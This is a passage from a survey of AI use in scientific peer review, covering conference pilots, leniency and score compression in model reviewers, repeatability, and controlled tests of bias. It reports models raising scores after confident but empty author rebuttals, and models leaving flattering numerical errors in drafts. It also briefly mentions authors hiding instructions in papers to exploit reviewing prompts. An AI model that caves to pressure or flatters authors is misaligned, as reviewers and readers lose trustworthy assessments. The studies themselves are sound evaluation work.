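| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system found significantly more flaws of every type. The significance pass alone found 53.2% of the significance flaws, but the finished review included only 44.8%, so the model must have dropped some valid points when it combined the passes.

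Many of the planted flaws were trivial, so missing one was not always a failure. Two people independently inspected 35 of them and agreed that only 22 were errors a reviewer should raise. The 22 included six of the seven correctness flaws, but only three of the seven presentation flaws and three of the seven significance flaws. The results for correctness are therefore the most informative.

The benchmark also did not count false alarms. A system that raises more objections will usually find more planted flaws, even if many of its other objections are wrong. The test shows that the staged system beats a simple prompt, but not how it compares with human reviewers, because none read the altered papers.

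### Other designs

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for AI in peer review: a tool for authors, a tool for reviewers, a supporting reviewer, and a complete replacement for human review. AAAI-26 used a model as a supporting reviewer. Most other conferences that have run experiments have kept to the first two roles, in which the model's text bears less directly on the decision.

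| Venue | What the model writes | Who sees it | When | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | A full review without a score | Authors, reviewers and chairs | In the first phase of review | The decision, through human judgement |
| ICLR 2025 | Comments on a submitted review | That reviewer and the program chairs | About an hour after the reviewer submits | The reviewer's text and scores |
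| ACL Rolling Review 2026 | Comments on a draft review | The reviewer who asks for them | While the reviewer is drafting | The reviewer's text |
| STOC 2026 and ICML 2026 | A report on the paper | Authors only | Before the submission deadline | The paper |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Answers to a reviewer's questions | The reviewer, with logs for the researchers | During the review | The review |

### Comments on reviewers' drafts

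The feedback system at ICLR 2025 only checked human reviews for three faults: vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) designed it to improve a reviewer's existing points, not to suggest new ones (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). Authors, area chairs and other reviewers could not see its comments, and the reviewer who received them was free to ignore them.

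The system used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two separately proposed comments on a review, a third merged their lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system posted the comments only if they passed four automated tests, including one that checked that they did more than restate the review. It rarely commented on a reviewer's misunderstandings of the paper, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

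The team ran this as a randomised trial. It selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of these received comments. Most of the selected reviews that received none already met the system's standards. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so about a third of the revisions would probably have happened without the comments.

ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that LLM feedback improved reviews "in 89% of the cases", which is misleading because the figure covers only reviewers who revised their text and adopted more than 60% of the comments. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews from this group without knowing which was which. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback did not revise their reviews. Across everyone selected for feedback,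 reviews grew by only about 14 words more than in the control group.

In the trial, authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers selected for feedback, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% more in return. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model's words ended up in reviews even though its comments were private. In one example from Thakkar and colleagues, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors could not tell that a model had written the questions.

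ACL Rolling Review offers reviewers an optional AI tool, REVAS, that flags comments that are vague or hard to verify, along with lazy objections such as calling a method too simple. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), the review form asks about AI tools, lists REVAS as a possible answer and shows the reviewer's answer to the authors. REVAS receives only the text of the review, which protects the paper's confidentiality but means it cannot detect when a reviewer has misread the paper. In the first round, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews improved after editing, but only by REVAS's own measure, and reviewers can learn to satisfy a checker without writing better criticism.

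### Advice to authors before submission

The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) that Google offered to authors at STOC 2026 and ICML 2026 looks for errors in the paper itself. The simplest way to find more errors would be to run a model many times, but this also produces more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that raises ten possible issues on each run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. On average, someone would need ten runs to find the error and would have to read

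10 runs × 10 issues = 100 issues

to recognise it.

PAT divides the work to try to avoid this. One agent splits the paper into sections by theme and assigns more compute to the difficult ones. Other agents check each section closely, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that the papers and theorems they mention exist. The version used at STOC was simpler and focused on errors in proofs.

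Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science that together contained 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors with a single prompt, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%. They say the preprint server arXiv would have caught more than half of the errors by running just a single prompt on each paper. But the test did not count false alarms, so it doesn't show how much checking arXiv or the authors would have had to do. Authors at the two conferences used an older version of PAT, built on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which may have missed more errors.

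In surveys, 97% of the authors who responded at STOC and 92.1% at ICML said they would use PAT again, but only 55.8% and 64.8%, respectively, said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can tolerate false objections because they know their own paper and can often dismiss them quickly. An area chair with the same report might need hours to rule one out, or might believe it.

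At STOC, 11.6% of respondents said PAT had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, compared with 35.4% at ICML for papers with theoretical results. To explain the difference, Jayaram and colleagues suggest that machine learning papers may be less mathematically rigorous. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 31% of ICML respondents with experimental results ran new experiments because of the feedback.

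The two accounts of the ICML programme give different figures for how helpful authors found it. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 responses rated the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the later paper reports 90.7% of 733. Neither explains the difference. PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers at ICML, so most of the authors who used it probably did not answer the survey. Google researchers helped write both accounts.

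Giving the feedback only to authors keeps the model's mistakes out of the decision. But Jayaram and colleagues warn that authors may fix only the obvious faults, making a weak paper look stronger than it is, and reviewers would then have to work harder to find the remaining problems.

EMNLP, a language processing conference, also has a programme to give authors AI-generated feedback in 2026. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes an anonymous survey about how useful and factually accurate the programme's reviews are. Taking part has no effect on decisions about papers.

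### What journals ask a model to check

The medical journal *NEJM AI* uses AI to make decisions faster. Its fast track combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days, according to Scalene (2025), a newsletter openly optimistic about AI review. Because the journal selects the papers, these results may not apply to ordinary submissions.

*NEJM AI* published its prompts and the models' responses in an appendix. AAAI kept its exact prompts secret to stop authors from tailoring papers to them or hiding instructions that exploit them. Secrecy makes this manipulation harder, but it also makes it harder for researchers to debate what the system should look for.

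*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) argues that venues need to debate which checks a model should run. A model can look for basic failures of integrity, such as invented references or missing data, without much controversy, but checks for preregistration, statistical significance or robustness are contentious because researchers disagree about how well these indicate good science. Even if the results only inform human reviewers, authors will start designing their work to pass the checks. Jessica accepts that authors can game any such system and asks developers to state what they assume each check shows about a paper's quality.

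*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) would be a natural place for a narrow check of soundness by a model. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* base acceptance on whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested, so a paper doesn't have to be important. A model used only to check the evidence could avoid judging significance, which AAAI's respondents thought models did badly. According to Jessica, TMLR is also receiving submissions faster, with 500 now arriving every 19 days rather than about every 60.

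TMLR also hides reviews from the other reviewers until all of them are in, although authors see each one as it arrives. Under its guidelines, editors will closely examine low-quality reviews that appear largely AI-generated, but the guidelines do not cover reviews that TMLR itself might commission from a model. If it did commission them, the rule that hides reviews would stop human reviewers from borrowing a model's objections before forming their own. AAAI has adopted a similar rule for 2027.

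The journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* is also running a trial. Wang, Çukur and colleagues (2026), in *AI Reviewer (AIR) Trial for Responsible, Secure, and Efficient Peer Review*, present it as a response to a growing number of submissions and a shortage of reviewers.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

NeurIPS is testing whether a model helps people while they write their reviews, and unlike AAAI it has a control group. For each paper in the experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns a reviewer to one of three conditions:

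1. The reviewer works without a model.
2. The reviewer can question a model through the conference's own reviewing website, with minimal guidance.
3. The reviewer can use the same model with more structured guidance.

Reviewers and authors must consent to take part. Area chairs assess the finished reviews without knowing which condition produced them. NeurIPS replaces people's names with random codes and records everything reviewers type and all the model's responses.

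Because conditions are assigned separately for each paper, the same person can review under more than one. The researchers, led by Joydeep Biswas of the AAAI-26 pilot, can then compare each person's reviews across conditions, which reduces the effect of some reviewers being harsher than others. They will also see from the logs whether reviewers asked the model to explain a proof or to find the paper's weaknesses, which ICML could learn only by asking reviewers.

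The comparison could still understate the model's effect. A reviewer might learn a useful approach from the structured guidance and apply it to the next paper without the model, or might privately use another chatbot in the unassisted condition. Area chairs may also reward longer reviews, as they seem to have done at ICML. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results yet.

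## Whether model reviews score papers too kindly

AAAI-26 left scores out of its AI reviews, so its pilot can't show whether GPT-5 would have scored papers too generously. Other researchers have had models score thousands of conference papers. Older models mostly gave higher scores than human reviewers did, especially to the weakest papers. Most of the newest models give lower scores than human reviewers. Both old and new models also show rating compression, which means they give most papers nearly the same score, making good and bad papers hard to tell apart.

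### How to measure leniency

The simplest measure is the mean gap between a model's scores and human scores for the same papers:

mean gap = average of (model score − human score)

A positive gap means that the model is more lenient than the human reviewers. But the gap can be zero even when the model and the reviewers disagree a lot about individual papers, as an example with four invented papers shows.

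| Paper | Human score | Model score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The averages match, but the model overrates both weak papers and underrates both strong ones. If a conference accepted every paper the model scored at least 5, B would get in. Raising the cutoff to 6 would reject both B and C, and no cutoff can separate them because the model gave them the same score.

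Researchers therefore also measure the gap separately for weak and strong papers, and compare the spread of the scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.2 for the human scores and 0.7 for the model's. Researchers may also check repeatability (whether a model gives a paper the same score when asked again). Repeatability is worth little by itself, since a model that gave every paper a 5 would be perfectly repeatable.

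Human scores are noisy, so some low-scoring papers are decent ones that happened to get harsh reviewers. Any new reviewer, human or model, will tend to score those papers higher. If a study sorts papers by their human scores and then compares the model's scores with those same scores, the model will seem to score weak papers too high and strong ones too low, even if it does neither. A study can avoid this by sorting the papers by one human review and comparing the model's scores with those from the other human reviews.

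### Benchmarks on conference papers

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. They told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, each one a paper whose human reviewers had all agreed on the score. The model's scores still averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers.

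The gap was much larger for weak papers. For ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, the model's scores were 2.48 points higher on average. For those with a human average of 7.5, they were 0.34 points lower.

Noise in the human scores explains part of this pattern, because Zhu and colleagues sorted papers by the same scores they compared the model with. Suppose that each paper had four reviewers, who were as inconsistent as those Cortes and Lawrence studied at NeurIPS 2014. About 80% of the variation in papers' average scores would then reflect quality that all reviewers see. For papers with a human average of 3.5, a new panel of human reviewers would be expected to give about

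5.7 − 0.8 × (5.7 − 3.5) ≈ 3.9

So noise would account for about 0.4 of the 2.48 points, or more if ICLR's reviewers were less consistent. Most of the gap probably comes from the model.

Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score of 5 or more, which they count as acceptable. They chose 5 because at least 95% of the papers in ICLR's lowest accepted tier had human averages above that. But a 5 at ICLR means slightly below acceptance, and some rejected papers must also have had human averages of 5 or more. The result shows that the model rarely gave very low scores, but it overstates how many bad papers a conference using the model would accept. The model also underrated some of the best work, giving a score of 8 or more to only 62 of the 91 papers in ICLR's top tier.

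The instructions greatly affected the scores. GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to half of the ICLR papers with the example papers and to about two-thirds without them. When told to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, it gave an 8 to 7% and a 6 to 73%. These results imply average scores of about 6.8, 7.3 and 5.8, respectively. The strict instruction brought the average close to the human one but also bunched the scores more tightly.

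*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 12 models and 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models were more lenient than the human reviewers, but by very different amounts. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.50 points higher than humans did at ICLR 2023, 1.81 higher at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 higher at NeurIPS 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was harsher than humans at both ICLR conferences, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and GPT-5.4-mini was harsher at all three conferences.

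The share of papers to which each model gave at least 8 out of 10 shows how little the models agreed.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.7% | 70.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 30.3% | 40.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 47.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.7% | 21.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
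| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Llama and GPT-5.4-mini were biased in opposite directions. One gave an 8 to nearly every paper and the other to almost none, so an 8 from either model could not pick out the best papers. The rating scale may also affect scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an 8 to almost no NeurIPS papers but to nearly half of the ICLR 2023 papers. ICLR's scale had no 7, so a model that would otherwise have given a 7 had to choose between 6 and 8.

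GPT-5-mini gave a score of 8 or higher to half of the ICLR 2023 papers in the first benchmark and to about a fifth in the second. The samples differ, but the second includes many accepted papers, so the different instructions probably explain most of the drop. A claim that GPT-5-mini is lenient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models overrate weaker papers, although their main results break down the gaps between model and human scores by model, conference and research area. A small average gap in a research area often hid large disagreements about individual papers. In neuroscience and AI safety, several models came close to the human average, but their scores for individual papers typically ranged from about 2 points below the human scores to 4 above.

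OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer versions of the models in both benchmarks. The results are still a useful warning about the methods, but they are a poor guide to what a reviewer would get from a chatbot today.

### AI-assisted reviews at real conferences

The model chooses the score in a benchmark, but in an AI-assisted review a person can change that score or choose one without asking the model. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how AI-assisted reviews score papers in practice. They ran the detector GPTZero on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them.

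They then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, using a third, human-written review to indicate the paper's quality. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was 0.45 points when the third reviewer gave the paper the lowest possible score.

Russo Latona and colleagues estimated the effect of AI-assisted reviews on decisions by comparing pairs of papers on similar topics. In each pair, one paper had an AI-assisted review where the other had a human one, and their remaining reviews were all human, with identical scores. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points among borderline papers.

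The ICLR reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have been more generous anyway. The randomised trial at ICML 2026 found almost no effect on scores, but it mainly tested help with understanding papers and polishing text, while some ICLR reviewers may have had a chatbot write the whole review. The ICLR results also reflect the chatbots of late 2023, which are long out of date.

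### Kindness to machine-written papers or to weak ones

Authors also use models, so conference organisers might worry that AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) tested this on more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues and classed a text as AI-assisted if more than an estimated 15% of it was machine-written.

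At first the results from ICLR 2024 and 2025 seemed to confirm the worry.

| Average score | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave both kinds of paper higher scores than human reviews did, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area did not change this. However, human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers much lower scores than the other papers, so the two rows cover papers of different quality.

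Sharma and colleagues next looked only at papers that had received both kinds of review, and calculated the difference in scores for each paper. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers fell to 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, an analysis that adjusted for research area found no clear evidence of extra leniency.

They then held back one human review of each paper to sort the papers by quality. Among papers that this reviewer scored 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. The difference almost vanished for better papers. All weak papers got this boost, but AI-assisted papers benefited more because they made up 6.2% of the weakest group and only 2.2% of the strongest.

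A rough calculation shows that this could explain the remaining 0.10 points. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers in the comparison were in the weakest group, compared with 27.5% of the human-written ones. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and treat all other papers alike, the average difference would be

(0.52 − 0.275) × 0.45 ≈ 0.11

One of the analyses still found that model reviews were extra lenient toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality, although it compared different papers with each other. The comparison within papers found no significant difference at any quality level, but it had only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers in the two middle groups. Sharma and colleagues' explanation fits most of their results, but they could have missed a modest preference for machine-written text.

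In a test without human involvement, GPT-4o reviewed 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It gave almost every paper between 6 and 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it. For human-written papers, its scores were 1.62 points higher than the human reviewers' scores, though the gap was 0.71 points for accepted papers. ICLR reviewers who used models scored papers only about a quarter of a point higher than their colleagues did. They may have lowered the model's score or ignored it, or perhaps they only asked it to polish the text.

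GPT-4o was too lenient as a reviewer but too strict when Sharma and colleagues gave it an area chair's task. They showed it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to recommend decisions. It recommended accepting 44, while the real area chairs had accepted 107. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and they chose it partly because GPT-5 might have seen the real reviews in training.

### Newer models are harsher

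*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. In November 2026 Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers still under review for ICLR 2027, so the models couldn't have learned the decisions in training. ICLR now uses a four-point scale, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

Reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of the papers in Guo's main sample of 24, after some exclusions. Reviews by Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 12%. Human reviews favoured accepting 31% of the same papers. The rate also fell for Google's models, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 33% or less for the three Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 29%.

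The main sample is tiny, but a larger test on 183 randomly chosen papers confirmed the change. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of them, and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%. Between the two versions, 95 papers moved from acceptance to rejection and no paper moved the other way. Among all initial human reviews at ICLR 2027, 23.6% favoured acceptance, so by that standard Opus 4.6 was far too generous and Opus 5.5 was too strict.

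Telling the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers did not fix this. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% on the main sample, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. A conference that had set a cut-off using Opus 4.6 would have needed a very different one for Opus 5.5 seven months later.

Part of the change is in the text of the reviews. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviews of 79 papers and used a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to infer the rating each text supported. The inferred ratings favoured acceptance for over a third of the Opus 4.6 texts but only 1% of the Opus 5.5 texts. The newer reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol classed 83% of the newer model's weaknesses as supported by the papers' text, compared with 87% of the older model's. So the newer model mostly found more to object to rather than inventing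 objections, though nobody checked how much the extra objections mattered.

Newer models still compress ratings. Together, the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while 12 of the 72 human reviews of the same papers gave a 1 or a 4. This can hurt excellent papers. Guo also tested papers that had won awards at leading conferences, excluding those a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 papers, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 18 of 20.

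Models' percentile rankings seem to reflect a paper's quality better than their ratings do. Guo also asked the models for each paper's percentile among all submissions. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings were no better than chance at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones, but its percentiles ranked the accepted paper higher about 66% of the time. The percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 also agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers), even though the two models' verdicts differed so much. A venue that wants a model's opinion of quality would do better to ask for a percentile ranking than for a score.

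Scores that cluster near the middle can look accurate. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how close reviewers' scores were to the average of the other human scores for 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and a human reviewer 0.835. But a reviewer who always gives a middling score avoids large misses, so reviewers can do well on this measure through caution as well as judgement. Sonnet's scores did contain some information, since they ranked accepted papers above rejected ones about 71% of the time.

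### The same paper ten times

*Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, a University of Auckland study by Yang and colleagues, tested the repeatability of AI reviews in October 2026. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the team generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did so for just over 30%.

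Voss considers even a one-point change between runs a serious failure. That is too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If a model gives its usual score with probability p on each run, and all papers are equally easy to score, it will do so ten times running with probability p to the power of 10. For GPT-6 Sol,

p¹⁰ = 0.565, so p ≈ 0.94

It would therefore give its usual score about 94% of the time, and the other two models would do so about 89% of the time. In reality, some papers probably get the same score every time, while others are on the border between two scores. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

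Guo found similar stability. Repeating the reviews of the main sample moved one paper across the line between rejection and acceptance for each version of Opus, and three to five for the two Gemini models. Changing to a newer version of the same model moved 15 or more. A venue that uses one fixed version can expect fairly steady scores, but they are steady partly because they are compressed. When a model only ever gives two ratings, a repeated review is less likely to produce a different one.

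GPT-6 Sol has already been followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, so the exact percentages will date quickly.

### Why a high score does not prove sycophancy

Many older models scored papers higher than people did. Sycophancy is one possible reason, but there are several others.

Human scores are an unreliable standard for judging whether a model is too kind. At ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. The difference is uncertain, but it suggests that when a model and a single reviewer disagree about a paper, the reviewer may well be the one who is wrong. Errors by individual reviewers can't explain why a model is kinder on average across hundreds of papers. But human scores also partly reflect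 local custom, including how selective a conference wants to be, which a model may not know.

Much of the leniency plausibly arises because the models lack information about the scoring scale. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compared four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human reviewers. According to Guo's summary, adding an area chair's guidance to the prompt cut the average difference from human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The guidance barely changed how the models ranked the papers relative to one another, as the correlation with the human ranking rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

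The effect of Zhu and colleagues' strict instruction doesn't rule out sycophancy, because a sycophantic model might also become harsher if the user seems to want harshness. GPT-4o's severity as an area chair is better evidence against a general tendency to please, since nobody told it to be strict.

Models can also give scores that are more favourable than their written comments. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 65% of 79 papers in its own reviews. When Guo removed the scores and showed it only its comments, it favoured accepting 28%. Part of that gap arises because the model could no longer see the paper. On a set of 22 papers, it favoured accepting 82% in its original reviews, 64% when it saw both the paper and its comments, and 36% when it saw only the comments.

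Respondents at AAAI-26 also complained that the AI reviews dwelt on minor issues, and Li and colleagues found that most models wrote reviews two to three times as long as human ones. The more likely explanation for the generous scores is that these models could find problems but were bad at judging how much each one should count. A tendency to please authors explains the results less well, because it would not usually produce a long list of faults.

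Researchers can establish sycophancy only by keeping the paper the same and changing whom a good review would please, for example by telling the model that the user wrote it. Average scores can't replace this test. Even a low average doesn't rule out sycophancy, because Opus 5.5 could recommend rejecting nine papers in ten and still review a paper more favourably when its author asks for the review.

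## Controlled tests of sycophancy and bias in model reviewers

In a controlled test, researchers give a model two versions of the same paper that differ in one respect. If the difference has nothing to do with the science, such as the authors' university, the verdict should stay the same. If one version contains a serious flaw, its verdict should be worse. Researchers don't need to know the paper's true quality for this, because each paper serves as its own standard:

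effect = average of (score for altered version − score for original version)

Researchers need to know how much the model's scores vary when it reviews the same input repeatedly, or they could mistake noise for bias. They also need to choose what to change in the input based on the fault they are testing for.

| What changes | What the verdict should do | What it means if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
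| The author objects without new evidence | Stay the same | Sycophancy |
| The user claims to have written the paper | Stay the same | Sycophancy |
| The paper contains a planted flaw | Get worse if the flaw is serious | The model missed the flaw or gave it too little weight |
| The author's name or university | Stay the same | Prestige bias |
| The wording is more or less confident | Stay nearly the same | Style bias |
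| A model wrote or polished the text | Stay the same if the science is equally good | Preference for machine prose |

Only tests that use pushback or claims of authorship measure sycophancy itself. The other faults can get a bad paper accepted just as easily, but they need different remedies. Telling a model to ignore the author's feelings won't help if it failed to detect the flaw. Researchers don't always distinguish these faults. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, attribute inflated scores to sycophancy, but they only compared the scores with human ones.

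### Authors who push back

Many conferences let authors respond to reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers can then change their scores. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models maintain their criticism when the rebuttal contains nothing new. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, a quarter of them rejected and the rest from three tiers of accepted papers. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10. The team then responded with a confident rebuttal that offered no evidence.

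Scores rose by 0.65 points on average with GPT 5.1 and by 0.42 with Gemini 2.5. The increase was about as large for rejected papers as for the best ones. According to the study's text, 81% of papers got a higher score and none got a lower one, though the share is 89% in a caption.

Random variation would have lowered some scores, so it can't explain the whole result. But the study doesn't describe a control in which the team asked for a final score without raising any objection. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which models changed 46% of their answers on classification tasks when asked only "are you sure?" Part of the half-point increase may therefore come from asking the model to reconsider, rather than from the author's confidence.

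Models are also sometimes right to give way, because some of their criticisms are mistaken. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave way in 58% of cases when challenged, but switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 15%. A better test of model reviewers would be to plant a flaw in a paper, wait for the model to point it out, and then have the author deny it. Raising the score after that would clearly be a mistake.

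Human reviewers change their scores too. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7% of reviews at EMNLP 2025, usually by half a point. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that the reviewer's original score and the other reviewers' scores were among the best predictors of a change, and authors can do little about either. The models gave way to empty rebuttals far more often than the EMNLP reviewers changed their scores, but the comparison is loose because real authors usually offer some evidence. A fair test would give human reviewers the same empty rebuttals.

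Wang and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only controlled test of whether model reviewers give way during rebuttal. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses rebuttals as something for models to write. The experiment used two models that are now about a year old. Newer models tend to give harsher initial reviews, but it is unclear whether they are less likely to give way when an author objects.

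### Users who say they wrote the paper

No published study seems to have tested whether models review a full scientific paper more kindly when told that the user, rather than a stranger, wrote it. This gap is significant because authors now routinely ask models for criticism before they submit.

In an AI-assisted review, the user is the reviewer, so a sycophantic model would tend to agree with the reviewer. A reviewer who mentions that a paper looks weak might get a long list of weaknesses, while one who says they like it might get reasons to accept it. The model would then reinforce first impressions without raising average scores, so comparing those averages would miss the problem. Researchers could test for this by varying the opinion the reviewer expresses.

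Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, tested a related kind of pressure on models that write papers. They planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 drafts, including four that made the paper's own method look better. They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the drafts, with a note in which the lead author told it not to weaken the headline results. When an automatic check showed the model the correct values from the data, it corrected all 96 flattering errors despite the note.

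When the check was optional, the model left about half of the flattering errors in place, with or without the note. This suggests that it missed the errors rather than leaving them in to please the author, and that some apparent sycophancy is a failure to check. However, this was one experiment with one model, and an instruction about numbers is easier to resist than a plea for a kinder judgement.

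### Flaws planted in papers

Researchers can test for that failure directly by planting flaws in papers. The largest benchmark of this kind is *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which uses papers accepted at ICML 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 picked out each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one no longer held. The team discarded errors that looked too easy, then had the model that planted each error search for it, and discarded those it found. This left 713 altered papers with one error each. Researchers inspected a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 valid.

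Five models then read the PDFs and listed up to ten suspect passages per paper, with the most serious first.

| Model | Error in its top 3 passages | Error in its top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These rates are low partly by design. Just before the final search, 1,358 of GPT 5's errors remained, and 632 of them survived it. GPT 5 therefore found

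(1,358 − 632) / 1,358 ≈ 53%

of its own errors, although it had an easier task because it knew that someone had broken a claim. The benchmark kept only the errors it missed. On the other hand, a reviewer who used GPT 5's list would have to check up to ten passages per paper, and the list would still miss the planted error about 60% of the time.

FLAWS uses prompts that tell models to look for errors, but people who use a chatbot for reviewing often just ask for a review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested this kind of request by planting 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. Each error contradicted something else in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results showed 2.25. With a normal review prompt, two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors. Neither model found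 any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

The models found fewer errors when Alharbi also gave them the paper's figures, yet their scores went up. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described the figures anyway. Both models are much weaker than the best current ones. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although a human check confirmed 92% of the judgements sampled.

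### Errors that barely change the score

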